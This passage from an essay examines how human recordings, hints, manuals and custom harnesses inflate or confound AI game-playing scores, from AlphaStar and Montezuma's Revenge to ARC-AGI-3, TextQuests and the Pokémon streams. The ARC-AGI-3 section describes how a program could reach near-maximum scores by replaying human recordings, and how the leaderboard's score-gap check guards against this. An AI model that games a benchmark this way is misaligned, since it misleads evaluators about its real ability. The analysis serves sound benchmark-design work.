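AlphaStar's training continued to use human games after the first stage. During later practice, AlphaStar received a penalty for choosing too differently from the model trained to imitate humans, and rewards for following the order in which human players had constructed buildings. Vinyals and colleagues also trained a version without any human data in a smaller experiment, on one map with one of the three races, and it was far weaker.

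AlphaStar's rank fairly reflects how well it played. It would have been wrong to claim that AlphaStar discovered how to play StarCraft on its own, because the only version that had to learn without human replays played badly.

### One video, one demonstration

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, a single recording was enough for an agent to learn from. *Playing Hard Exploration Games by Watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary videos of the game. These show the screen but not the buttons pressed, so behavioural cloning was impossible. The videos also differed in size and colour.

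"Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube" (2018) trained a network to recognise the same moment of Montezuma's Revenge in different videos. It then placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of one video and gave the agent a small reward each time it reached the next one. The agent still had to find out which buttons to press, but it had frequent feedback, and it averaged 41,098 points. The best agents that used neither demonstrations nor saved states averaged about 11,500 that year.

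In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent backwards through saved states from one human game, and it scored 74,500. They moved the starting point back whenever the agent did at least as well as the human from there in 20% of its attempts. They rewarded the agent only for scoring, not for copying the human's actions. Go-Explore later used the same procedure to make its own routes reliable.

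The twelve-door game shows why this is so effective. An agent that starts in the first room and guesses at random needs almost 17 million tries on average. If it starts in the last room instead, it finds the right door after four tries on average. It then starts in the eleventh room and needs about four more, and so on back to the first room, for a total of 48. The winner's positions remove nearly all of the difficulty, even though the agent never sees the winner's key presses.

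So an agent that did not imitate human play can still owe its success to a human recording. A careful claim about such an agent has to include both the recording and how the agent used it.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes a long chain of steps, from punching a tree to smelting iron. In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI wanted to train an AI to do this from online videos, which again lack the key presses. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They used these recordings to train a network to infer the key presses from the picture, then used the network to fill in the missing key presses for 70,000 hours of online video.

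A model trained to imitate these videos could chop trees and make a crafting table. After further practice, with rewards for each useful item, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A model given the same practice without first learning from the videos earned almost no reward.

*Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that found diamonds in Minecraft without any recordings of human play. It learns to predict what will happen next and practises on those predictions. Every run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at Minecraft's normal speed.

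DreamerV3 had an easier task than OpenAI's model in some respects, so its success does not show that the videos were unnecessary. It could craft items with single commands, and blocks broke faster, while OpenAI's model had to drag items around with a mouse. DreamerV3 also received a reward at each of 12 milestones, such as the first plank, the first furnace and the first iron pickaxe, chosen by somebody who knew how to get a diamond. It therefore relied on human knowledge, even though it trained without human data.

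| Game | With human recordings | Without them | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Better for less than a day | Much better afterwards | Way of training; same network design |
| *StarCraft II* | Above 99.8% of players | Far weaker in a small experiment | Nothing within the small experiment |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 41,098 and 74,500 points | About 11,500 points; 43,763 for Go-Explore without domain knowledge | Training methods, use of saved states |
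| Minecraft, OpenAI | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games | Almost no reward | Nothing important |
| Minecraft, DreamerV3 | Not tried | A diamond in every run | Easier controls than OpenAI's |

*Results with and without human recordings, 2016 to 2025.*

### Copying a NetHack bot

NetHack has more recordings than almost any other game used in AI research, but the recordings of human play contain only screen output, not key presses. Researchers who want key presses have mostly used AutoAscend, the hand-coded bot that won the NetHack Challenge, because it can generate as many labelled games as they need.

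For *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus recorded 109,907 games played by the bot AutoAscend, with more than three billion steps in total, and trained networks to imitate them. The median game took 27,496 key presses, so an imitator that matched the bot 99.9% of the time would still differ from it about 27 times per game, and one bad move can kill the hero permanently.

Part of the problem was that the key presses didn't show what the bot was trying to do. AutoAscend switches between 11 strategies, such as fighting and exploring, and the same screen can call for different actions under different strategies. Piterbarg and colleagues therefore changed the bot's code to record the current strategy at every step. Networks that also learned to predict the strategy scored 40% higher on average. A larger network without the strategy labels did no better than the original,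 so the improvement came from the labels and not from the network's size.

Piterbarg and colleagues' best imitator more than doubled the median score of earlier neural networks trained only on recordings. Further training through playing the game raised scores again, but all the networks still scored well below AutoAscend. Scores rose so slowly with the number of recordings that the researchers did not expect more data alone to close the gap.

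Their method was game-general, as they deliberately left out the hand-built NetHack rules that other teams had used, but the recordings were entirely specific to NetHack. AutoAscend's makers had taken facts from the source code and the wiki, and the networks learned some of these from recordings of the bot acting on them.

In *Learning About Progress From Experts*, Bruce and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the human recordings to estimate how far a player had progressed, then rewarded an agent for making progress. As with the YouTube checkpoints, the agent learned from people where to go but had to work out how to get there itself.

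### Slay the Spire: 13.8 million games or a general education

By 2026 the most interesting comparison involved *Slay the Spire*, a single-player card game. The player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. A deck that wins early fights easily can be hopeless against the last boss, so a player may not discover a bad choice for an hour.

Amber Eye, 8e9f's engine, won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty, including 19 in a row. The test covered one character, the Ironclad. The engine had learned from 13.8 million games, which would take a person more than 1,500 years to play at an hour per game. It controlled a real copy of the game through a modified version of CommunicationMod, an add-on that passes the game's state to a program. 8e9f uploaded videos of all 100 games.

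General language models play the same game in SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win up to 20% of runs at the hardest setting. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the models have to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. At the base difficulty, Astra won 98%.

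Does this mean that learning from play beats everything that a language model has read about the game? The two results can't settle that, because too much else differs:

- Amber Eye practised this one game for a month. A language model brings whatever it picked up from general training.
- Amber Eye receives the state of the game as data. The models have to read the screen and can misclick.
- Amber Eye searches ahead in a simulator before each move. The models have no simulator.

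Nobody has reported how Amber Eye plays without its search or how Astra plays with Amber Eye's simulator, so we can't tell which difference accounts for most of the gap.

Amber Eye's result shows that bad luck is not what keeps the models at 20%. The engine can't see the next card either, so skill must be enough to win about nine games in ten, at least with the Ironclad. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games at this difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart, but a sample of 100 games is too small to show that Amber Eye is better than those players. SpireClimb is evidence about systems that, unlike Amber Eye, can also write software and play *Portal*.

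The original *Slay the Spire* came out nearly a decade ago, so writing about it has had plenty of time to enter the models' training data. To see how much this mattered, Epoch AI also tested the models on *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original didn't come solely from prior knowledge. This is correct, but the sequel brings back characters such as the Ironclad, so knowledge of the original probably still helped.

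The sequel also has a specialist, which offers a somewhat closer comparison. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained one network per character on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions from its own play. At the hardest setting, the networks won 62–77% of runs without searching ahead, and 68–80% when they searched ahead in the hardest fights. Human players of all levels won 11–20% of the runs at that difficulty that they uploaded to a community site. Astra's 35% comes from an earlier version of the game, and Astra again had to use the screen.

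The Fool, one of the characters AlphaDefect plays, was added to the game only about one version before the test. There can't have been many expert recordings of the character, yet its network won 62% of its games without search. Learning from play has a clear advantage over imitation when players haven't had time to become experts.

The networks still received human knowledge and information from the game's internals in other ways. Their inputs included a table from the game's data listing each card's cost, type and effects, as well as values the game engine had calculated, such as each card's exact damage. When Chen and colleagues removed these calculated values in a test with the Ironclad, the win rate fell by 8.3 percentage points. When they instead removed the information identifying each card, relic and enemy, the network won no runs. During training, the part of the network that estimates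 the chance of winning also received the order of the hidden cards, but the part that chooses moves never did.

Chen and colleagues disclose one small use of human games in a footnote, a kind of detail that few developers report. Early in training, the network for the Defect character earned a reward based on how its deck size compared with that of winning human decks. The researchers later removed this reward. The reward probably made little difference, because the networks for the Regent and the Silent had no such help and came within about five points of the Defect's.

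### The human recordings of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize has collected and published recordings of people playing ARC-AGI-3. These could reveal the games' rules, which nobody taking the test is supposed to know beforehand. Whether this harms the benchmark depends on which games a developer reports scores for.

An agent could get full marks on the recorded games by replaying the recordings. If four people finish a level in 10, 12, 20 and 30 actions, so that the baseline is 20, a program that repeats the fastest recording gets (20/10)^2 = 4, which is capped at the maximum of 1.15. Even the slowest recording earns (20/30)^2 = 44%. The program needs no model, and if it uses the fastest recording of each level, it will look more efficient than any of the people it copied.

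The same files record games other than the hidden ones, but an agent could still learn from them how people explore, for example by pressing each key once and then testing whatever moved. That would be legitimate in the Kaggle contest, where entrants could prepare as they liked, but it would not suit the official leaderboard, which tries to exclude such preparation.

ARC Prize accepts a community result for its verified leaderboard only if the scores on the public and semi-private games are within 15 percentage points of each other. This guards against programs that only replay recordings, which would score close to 100% on the public games and close to 0% on the semi-private ones. The check is weaker against an agent that has learned how humans explore, because those habits work on both sets.

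The recordings are most useful for studying how people play. Outsiders can use them to check the human baselines, which determine every ARC-AGI-3 score, and to compare what people and agents use their actions for. For example, two players who each take 40 actions to finish a level get the same score, but the recordings may show that one took 30 actions to learn what the keys do, while the other understood the keys at once and then walked in circles.

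### Should an agent be allowed to watch?

People often learn from demonstrations. A chess pupil studies old games, and a new NetHack player may watch an expert before trying a difficult level. A pupil who refused to study other people's games would seem stubborn, not talented. Watching is also safer than trial and error when mistakes have serious consequences. An agent that could watch a task once and then do it under new conditions would be very useful. On this view, banning demonstrations means testing agents under a handicap that people rarely accept for themselves.

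But copying a demonstration is different from learning from it, and many of the agents above needed enormous numbers of examples. AlphaStar trained on 971,000 games, more than any human player has watched, so the analogy with a pupil is weak for such systems. The analogy is stronger for the agent that learned *Montezuma's Revenge* from one human game, but that agent also practised from the human's saved positions, which no pupil can do.

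The case against demonstrations is that they can hide whether an agent can explore. ARC Prize divides the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests into four parts: exploration, modeling how the game works, goal-setting, and planning and execution. An agent that has watched someone win doesn't have to work out the goal. It has also seen which objects matter, so it can skip most of the exploration and much of the modeling. It still has to carry out a plan, unless the recording shows the level it is about to play.

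The history of these experiments supports this objection. In Go, where even random players get useful feedback, human games soon became unnecessary. In *StarCraft II* and in OpenAI's Minecraft experiment, where random play makes almost no progress, the same kind of agent did badly without human data. Demonstrations therefore helped most in the games where the agents could not explore, and an agent that scores well with demonstrations may have hardly any ability to explore.

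This is a reason to keep results obtained with recordings separate from those obtained without them, but not to ban recordings from every test. A good test of learning by watching would show people and agents the same recording of a game's first level, then score them on the later levels. It would need its own human baseline, because the people who set the current one for ARC-AGI-3 had to start without seeing anyone play.

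## Hand-written hints, manuals and walkthroughs

An agent that studies a recording can see what a player did but has to work out why. Written help can give the reason, so one sentence may save more work than an hour of video. ARC Prize treats even the names of its games as spoilers, and players see only a four-character code, such as ls20. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers keep the longer, informal names private because a name could reveal a game's goal or how it works.

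At the other extreme is a walkthrough, a complete list of steps to the ending. Most written help falls between the two.

### Five kinds of help with one puzzle

In *Zork I*, a text adventure that Infocom published in 1980, a dam holds back a reservoir with a trunk of jewels at the bottom. The dam has a control panel with a bolt and a green bubble. A maintenance room nearby contains a wrench and four coloured buttons. To open the gates and drain the reservoir, the player has to press the yellow button, which lights the bubble, then go back and turn the bolt with the wrench.

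| Kind of help | Example | What the player still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of controls | Type short commands such as OPEN DOOR. | Find out what the goal is and everything else |
| Manual | Collect the treasures. | Suspect that the reservoir hides one and find a way to drain it |
| General strategy | Draw a map, examine everything and keep every tool. | Connect the wrench, the buttons and the bolt |
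| Hint for the puzzle | Activate the panel before you turn the bolt. | Find the right button |
| Walkthrough | Push the yellow button, return to the dam, turn the bolt with the wrench. | Type |

*Written help with the dam in* Zork I*, from weakest to strongest.*

(The author of the control list has to be careful too. If the sample command were TURN BOLT WITH WRENCH, the list would be a hint.)

How much a hint, manual or walkthrough gives away depends on the game. Most *Zork* players know from the start that they are looking for treasure, so the manual gives away little. In ARC-AGI-3, one sentence about the goal would be a serious spoiler.

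### TextQuests: the same games with and without hints

The Center for AI Safety had 22 language models play the 25 Infocom games in TextQuests with and without the full text of the official hint booklets, to measure how much the hints helped. Infocom sold these booklets as InvisiClues. Each run lasted at most 500 commands.

The condition without hints still included a fair amount of help. Infocom packaged its games with booklets and other printed items, known as feelies, and players need some of them to solve the puzzles, so the models received this text in both conditions. They also had the game's title and could return to any earlier step, as if they had saved after every command.

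The score is the share of a game's essential milestones the model reached, averaged over the 25 games. Infocom's own scoring would have been a poor measure because it also rewards detours.

| Model | Without hints | With hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
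| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

*Average progress in TextQuests for eight of the 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Another table in the paper gives GPT-5 71.2% with hints.*

No model finished a game without hints, and all 22 made more progress with them. GPT-5 gained 32 points with hints, about half the gap to a perfect score, but only 3.4 points from 300 extra commands without hints. Hints also seem to have helped more than saved states, which raised the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by a little over 10%.

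The strongest models gained the most from hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini were almost level without hints, but with hints Gemini made nearly twice as much progress. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the same booklets and gained only about one point. So the two conditions measure partly different abilities, and a ranking from one can't replace a ranking from the other.

The Center for AI Safety treats the condition with hints as a test of whether a model can work through a long document and apply cryptic advice to its current situation. It stresses that the booklets are not walkthroughs. For the dam, the booklet explains how to operate the panel in three steps: the bolt turns, turning it requires the wrench, and the panel must be active. An entry about the green bubble then points to the buttons in the maintenance room. After reading these hints, a player has four buttons to try, so the hints are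 quite close to a walkthrough.

The Center for AI Safety also compares the models' task with the one human players faced, but the models received every line of the answers at once, including answers to questions they hadn't reached yet. Infocom printed the answers in invisible ink, and human players revealed them one line at a time with a special marker, so someone who had forgotten about the bolt could uncover the first line and stop.

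Even so, most models failed to finish most of the games. The Center for AI Safety blames this largely on the length of the record that models must track, which can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Models acted as if they had picked up things they hadn't, or walked in circles. A hint about how to solve a puzzle doesn't help a model that can't find its way to the puzzle. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, though they only had to reverse the directions they had taken on the way up.

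### Manuals before models could play

Researchers had tried to use written help before language models played games well. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used the manuals released by Atari's game developers to help train an agent. The agent could not read, so one part of the system extracted and summarised the useful passages, and another used them to infer what should happen when the player's character touched an object. The system then added a reward for these encounters to the agent's normal training.

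The manual for a skiing game might warn players against hitting trees. Without it, a learning agent may only see a bad time at the end of the slope and need many runs to find out that trees were the cause. An agent given the manual can lose points as soon as it hits a tree, but it still has to learn by practice how to steer. The manual identifies some good or bad outcomes but not the moves that lead to them, much like the checkpoints that other researchers took from YouTube videos of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

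*SPRING* (2023) describes an agent based on GPT-4 that played Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as drinking water, making a stone pickaxe and collecting iron. The agent used Danijar Hafner's 2021 research paper about Crafter as its manual, reading text from the paper's LaTeX source, the file used to typeset it.

| Text the agent received | Model | Average reward |
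|---|---|---|
| None of the paper | GPT-4 | 0.5 |
| Description of the actions | GPT-4 | 8.2 |
| Full paper | GPT-4 | 12.3 |
| Full paper | GPT-3.5 | 3.3 |

*Reward in Crafter, from* SPRING*. The game gives one point for each new achievement and takes a little away for injuries.*

The description of the actions accounts for about two thirds of the gain from the full paper. It is a list of controls, and their names reveal a lot about Crafter. A player who sees an action called "make stone pickaxe" learns that stone pickaxes exist and are probably worth having. The keys in ARC-AGI-3 have no such descriptive names.

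When given the full paper, SPRING scored 88% higher on Crafter's main measure than the best agent that had learned from play, and earned 5% more reward. It needed no training, while the other agents typically needed millions of steps. Its advantage was largest for achievements that require many preparatory steps, such as making stone pickaxes and collecting iron, which it did more than ten times as often.

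This is good evidence that GPT-4 could turn a technical paper into decent play. The comparison with learning agents was uneven, because they had to discover the chain of tools that SPRING could read about. SPRING still had to discover some of the quantities, however. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that reused the same text as its Crafter manual, points out that the text omits the amount of wood needed for a crafting table and the amount of stone needed for a furnace.

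The same help can also be less useful to a newer model. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that SPRING did worse with GPT-4-turbo, possibly because the model followed instructions more consistently and so got stuck more often. AgentKit's agent, which reflected on its experience and planned explicitly, earned 80% more reward than SPRING with GPT-4-turbo. How useful a manual is therefore depends on the model and on what else the agent can learn.

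### The Duke harness

Advice can also be part of the harness, either in the prompt or in the choice of tools. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University built one that let a model write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, a model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

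ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could perceive the grid and use the controls well enough to play, since it had the same grid and controls in both TR87 runs. That seems right. The paper also concludes that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to games their makers haven't seen.

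The two scores don't support this second conclusion very well, because TR87 was not one of the three games the team had worked with. The harness helped enormously in one game and not at all in the other, though both were apparently new to it.

There is also evidence that the team's approach worked more widely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the same researchers with a self-reported 50.2% on the public games. An agent that was perfect on the three known games and useless on the other 22 would get 3/25 = 12%. To reach 50.2%, it must have averaged at least

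(25 × 50.2 − 3 × 100) / 22 ≈ 43%

on the other 22, unless the researchers had adapted it to them in the meantime. The Duck, Tufa Labs' winning entry in the first round of the Kaggle contest, worked in a similar way, according to ARC Prize, and it had to play hidden games. A tool for searching one's own notes contains much less about a game than a written strategy does, so it isn't surprising that it transfers better.

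### The Symbolica dispute

On 25 March 2026, the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, the AI company Symbolica announced that its agent had scored 36.08% on the public games. According to Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent passed 113 of 182 levels and finished 7 of the 25 games at a cost of $1,005. It used Opus 4.6 in a harness where one copy of the model directed the work without touching the game, while other copies played and sent back short summaries. Symbolica reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% without the harness, at a cost of $8,900.

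In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News, lairv then relayed Symbolica's claim that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and linked to the published prompts.

The defence came from a user called cxdorn, who had worked on early versions of Agentica, Symbolica's general toolkit for agents, but not on the agent that played ARC-AGI-3. cxdorn argued that Agentica suits any application, but the part that connects it to a particular application has to be specific to that application, and that a prompt should explain how best to use the tools. cxdorn saw the experiment as giving the agent a simple and efficient way to play, "short of telling the agent any solutions", and seeing how it did.

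These positions are compatible. Chollet objected that somebody had written the prompts for ARC-AGI-3, which is domain-specific overfitting by ARC Prize's definition. cxdorn replied that the prompts did not contain solutions to individual games. The claim that lairv relayed is harder to defend, since even cxdorn accepted that part of the harness was specific to its application.

Symbolica's scores on individual games offer a rough check on whether the prompts contained solutions. Three of the 25 games had been public since the previous summer, so Symbolica would have had the most time to write solutions for those. The agent scored 77.59% on ft09, 17.14% on vc33 and 7.13% on ls20, an average of 34%, compared with 36% on the other 22 games. Three games is a very small sample, but these scores don't suggest that the agent had special help with the familiar games.

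Other users objected to the comparison in the headline. One asked what Opus would score with the same harness, which Symbolica had already measured. A better objection was that Symbolica used the public games, which ARC Prize considers much easier than the hidden ones and never uses for official scores. To show how little such scores prove, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

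The 36% is therefore a valid result for Opus with a harness made for ARC-AGI-3, but it isn't evidence that Opus could handle a kind of game nobody had prepared it for. It also doesn't show how much the written advice contributed, because the harness added code, division of labour and summaries at the same time. Measuring the advice's contribution would require another run with the ARC-specific sentences deleted. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with one of ARC Prize's own harnesses, which suggests that the strongest models don't need such advice.

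### Who wrote the hint?

ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence. Its deeper objection to harnesses like Symbolica's is that a good prompt may contain a lot of its author's intelligence, though the author isn't always a person.

An agent can write hints for itself. In Agno's open-source project ARC-AGI-Arcade, an agent keeps a manual for each game and reads it on later levels. Bedi quotes entries from a game in which clicking a red block reverses gravity. The agent noted that each red block works only once and that some striped blocks kill only on their striped side. It also withdrew an earlier note about having crossed a hazard, because the recorded screen showed that the way had been clear.

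Notes like these record what the agent learned from play, using its own actions. The official Standard harness allows them, and many agents on the community leaderboard use them. Keeping notes isn't enough by itself to ensure a high score, though. On that leaderboard, the self-reported scores of agents that keep memories or notes range from 5.2% to 85.1%.

Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rewrites its notes, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt during play. It started *Pokémon* with no hand-made tools or earlier memories. If its prompt ends up full of *Pokémon* advice, the agent learned that advice itself, even if the prompt reads as though a fan of the game wrote it.

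Agno also gave GPT-5.6's finished manuals to other models.

| Model | Without manuals | With GPT-5.6's manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.33 | 96.42 |
| Grok-4.6 | 37.40 | 89.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.92 | 83.46 (unfinished) |

*RHAE on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, from Bedi's report for Agno.*

The manuals also cut Gemini's output from 195,000 to 65,000 tokens per game. The score of 96.42 comes from Gemini's second run with the manuals. The first run scored 88.78, which is still a large gain. This is useful for a company that wants a cheap model to do routine work. Bedi compares the approach to an apprenticeship, noting that nobody expects a new employee to work out a company's code from first principles.

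It is unclear whether the manuals contained understanding or just solutions. Bedi argues that they can't have contained stored solutions, because Gemini got stuck at level 6 of lf52, the game for which the agents had written the most notes. But this shows only that the notes for lf52 were not a working walkthrough, and the notes for the other 24 games might have been.

Another of Bedi's examples is more convincing. GPT-5.6 had crossed a diagonal in 18 single steps. Gemini read the manual's description of that diagonal, crossed it in 7 clicks, and won the game in 104 actions instead of 120. An agent that only copied a list of moves could not have found the shorter way. However, the description gave Gemini information about the level it was about to play.

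The score also leaves out the actions used to gather the information. GPT-5.6 used 9,422 actions in its first run through the games, and Gemini's score counts only Gemini's own 8,308. On a level with a human baseline of 20 actions, one model might explore and finish in 20, and a second might read the first model's notes and also finish in 20. The second would get full marks, but if the two counted as a team, they would have used 40 actions and would score (20/40)^2 = 25%.

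| Author | Example | Does the agent's action count include the cost of learning it? |
|---|---|---|
| The game's maker | Atari manuals, InvisiClues | No |
| A researcher | The Crafter paper | No |
| The harness's maker | Symbolica's prompts | No |
| Another model | GPT-5.6's manuals | No |
| The agent, in this run | Notes from earlier levels | Yes |
| The agent, in an earlier run | GPT-5.6's repeat runs | No |

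*Authors of written help.*

By this measure it makes little difference whether a person or a model wrote the hint.

### Would the advice help on unseen games?

Nearly everyone would accept "try to win" in a prompt but reject a walkthrough. One proposal is to allow only game-general advice, meaning advice that would help equally on games its author never saw. This rule would allow "Press each key once and watch what changes" but not "The yellow button lights the bubble." It would also exclude a guide with a chapter on each of the 25 public games, which helps with many games but wouldn't help equally with others.

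The test can produce a number. Suppose some advice raises a model's score from 20% to 60% on games the author knew, and from 20% to 30% on games the author had never seen. The part of the gain that depends on knowing the games is

(60 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 30 points

and the other 10 points come from advice that transfers.

This works only if the two sets of games are equally hard. ARC Prize made its hidden games harder than the public ones, so even completely general advice might help less on them. A model that can't do the rest of the task may also gain nothing from a good hint, and Claude Haiku 3.5 gained almost nothing from hints in TextQuests. A fairer design would split the games at random between two writers, have each write a guide from their half, and test both guides on both halves. Any difference in difficulty between the halves would then affect both guides.

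It is harder to decide which unseen games count. The hint "draw a map" helps in most text adventures but not in card games. Symbolica's prompts might well help on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, which would be enough for the Kaggle contest, but they would probably do little for a model playing NetHack. ARC Prize's official leaderboard would exclude them because it applies the stricter standard, that hints should also help in games outside the benchmark.

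Advice that would help in almost any unfamiliar game can still do part of the agent's job. For example, a prompt might include instructions to guess the goal, find the easiest action that could prove the guess wrong, and check every new rule against everything the agent has seen. These instructions would give the agent a method of exploring, when the benchmark is supposed to test whether it has one of its own. ARC Prize's prompt contained no such method at launch.

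InvisiClues, by contrast, are useless outside the game they describe, so they fail the test completely. TextQuests still uses them well, because it reports scores both with and without them. A third run with only general advice, such as to draw a map and examine everything, would show how much of GPT-5's 32-point gain came from the answers to particular puzzles.

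## The software around the model and why scores cannot be compared

TextQuests could measure the effect of hints because the Center for AI Safety ran the same models with and without them and changed nothing else. Developers who build a harness rarely run this kind of comparison. They tend to publish one score for one model in one harness, and readers compare it with somebody else's score for a different model in a different harness.

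Suppose model A scores 70% in an elaborate harness and model B scores 30% in a plain one, and nobody has tested either model in the other harness.

| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | ? | 70% |
| Model B | 30% | ? |

If model A has a published score of 70% in an elaborate harness and model B has one of 30% in a plain harness, the 40-point difference could come entirely from the harness. This would be the case if A scored 30% in the plain harness and B scored 70% in the elaborate one. If both models kept their scores after swapping harnesses, the difference would come entirely from the models. B could also be the better model in both harnesses, for example if A scored 10% in the plain one and B scored 90% in the elaborate one.

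Running all four combinations shows which model does better in each harness, but neither may lead in both. If the missing scores are 20% for A and 60% for B, B leads by 10 points in the plain harness and A leads by 10 points in the elaborate one.

### Claude, Gemini and GPT play Pokémon

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are nearly identical role-playing games in which the player explores a large map, catches creatures and fights other trainers for badges. In early 2025, Anthropic promoted Claude 3.7 Sonnet by citing its progress in *Red*, and Anthropic employee David Hershey ran a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, then set up Gemini Plays Pokémon for *Blue*.

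By April, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude, after about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argues that this doesn't show which model is better, because the two harnesses gave the models different tools and information. Gemini received more detailed text labels and a text version of a map, which helped a lot because both models were bad at reading the screen. Claude had a tool that walked the hero to any valid spot on the screen. When somebody on Reddit asked Zhang why Gemini had done so much better, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

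OpenAI's models soon had a stream too. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared the three setups as they were in mid-2025.

| Setup | Information besides the picture | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Pathfinder, knowledge base | Summaries in files |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, tile properties, where the hero can walk | Running code, pathfinding helper, tools that Gemini made | Notepad, map markers |
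| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, state of the team, money, tile colours | Buttons, a minimap the model built | Goal tracker, notepad |

*What three Pokémon harnesses supplied, from Karten and colleagues.*

According to *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), Gemini played *Pokémon* about as well without the screen image. The data in its harness were so complete that it hardly needed the image. The run is therefore poor evidence that Gemini could read a *Pokémon* screen.

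Zhang also kept changing the harness during the first run. On 14 April Gemini got a pathfinding helper, a copy of Gemini that plans routes, and used it to solve a maze in the Rocket Hideout. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes this as a development run and gives its length as 813 hours. A second run, with the finished harness, took 406 hours, but Zhang had started it with a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even these two Gemini runs therefore differ in both model and harness, so the shorter time can't be credited to the harness alone.

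The projects also reported "steps", "actions" and "turns" without a shared definition, as Karten and colleagues point out. If the hero walks ten tiles, a harness that counts button presses records ten actions, while one that counts pathfinder calls records only one. GPT-5's 6,470 steps to finish *Red* therefore can't be compared with Claude's 35,000 actions for a small part of the same game.

### "No, it's not cheating"

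Viewers accused Zhang of helping Gemini too much. Zhang replied on the project's information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), that the interventions were not cheating because they improved Gemini's reasoning in general and, with one exception, were not specific hints. The exception was telling Gemini to talk to a certain villain twice to get a key, which a bug in the game makes necessary. A copy of Gemini also wrote advice on what to do next, but it drew on its own training data. Zhang considered using an outside walkthrough but decided against it to keep things fair.

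The claim about specific hints is a little too strong. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that Zhang also told Gemini to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve its maze, though Gemini ignored this and left the floor. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* mentions a limit on the use of escape items and a "Boulder Puzzle Strategist", a copy of Gemini that worked out how to push boulders. Zhang added it for the puzzles in one late cave. Building it required knowing that the game contains such puzzles and that Gemini found them hard.

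Zhang's defence of the minimap is better. The map filled in only as Gemini explored, and Zhang argued that people naturally build a map in their heads, which language models could not yet do. A map of places already visited gives away little about the rest of the game. But because the harness tracked where Gemini had been, finishing *Blue* isn't evidence that Gemini can do this itself.

The accusation of cheating also depends on a claim that Gemini was the better player, which Zhang never made. The information page contains a request not to treat the stream as a benchmark and a warning against direct comparison with Claude. Google was somewhat less careful. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads a Google product team, advertised Gemini's lead, though with the caveat that the next best model had "a different agent harness".

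A harness can include enough software to make the model unnecessary. Hershey thought it would be "trivial to build a better computer program to beat Pokemon" with Claude as one part of it. PokeBotBad, a hand-programmed bot with no language model, finished the game in under two hours in 2017.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues organised the PokéAgent Challenge in 2025 to make such results comparable. In its speedrunning track, agents play *Pokémon Emerald*, a later game, until they beat the first gym leader. The organisers divide the route into 15 milestones and measure how long an agent takes. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, whereas the three streams had paused it between actions.

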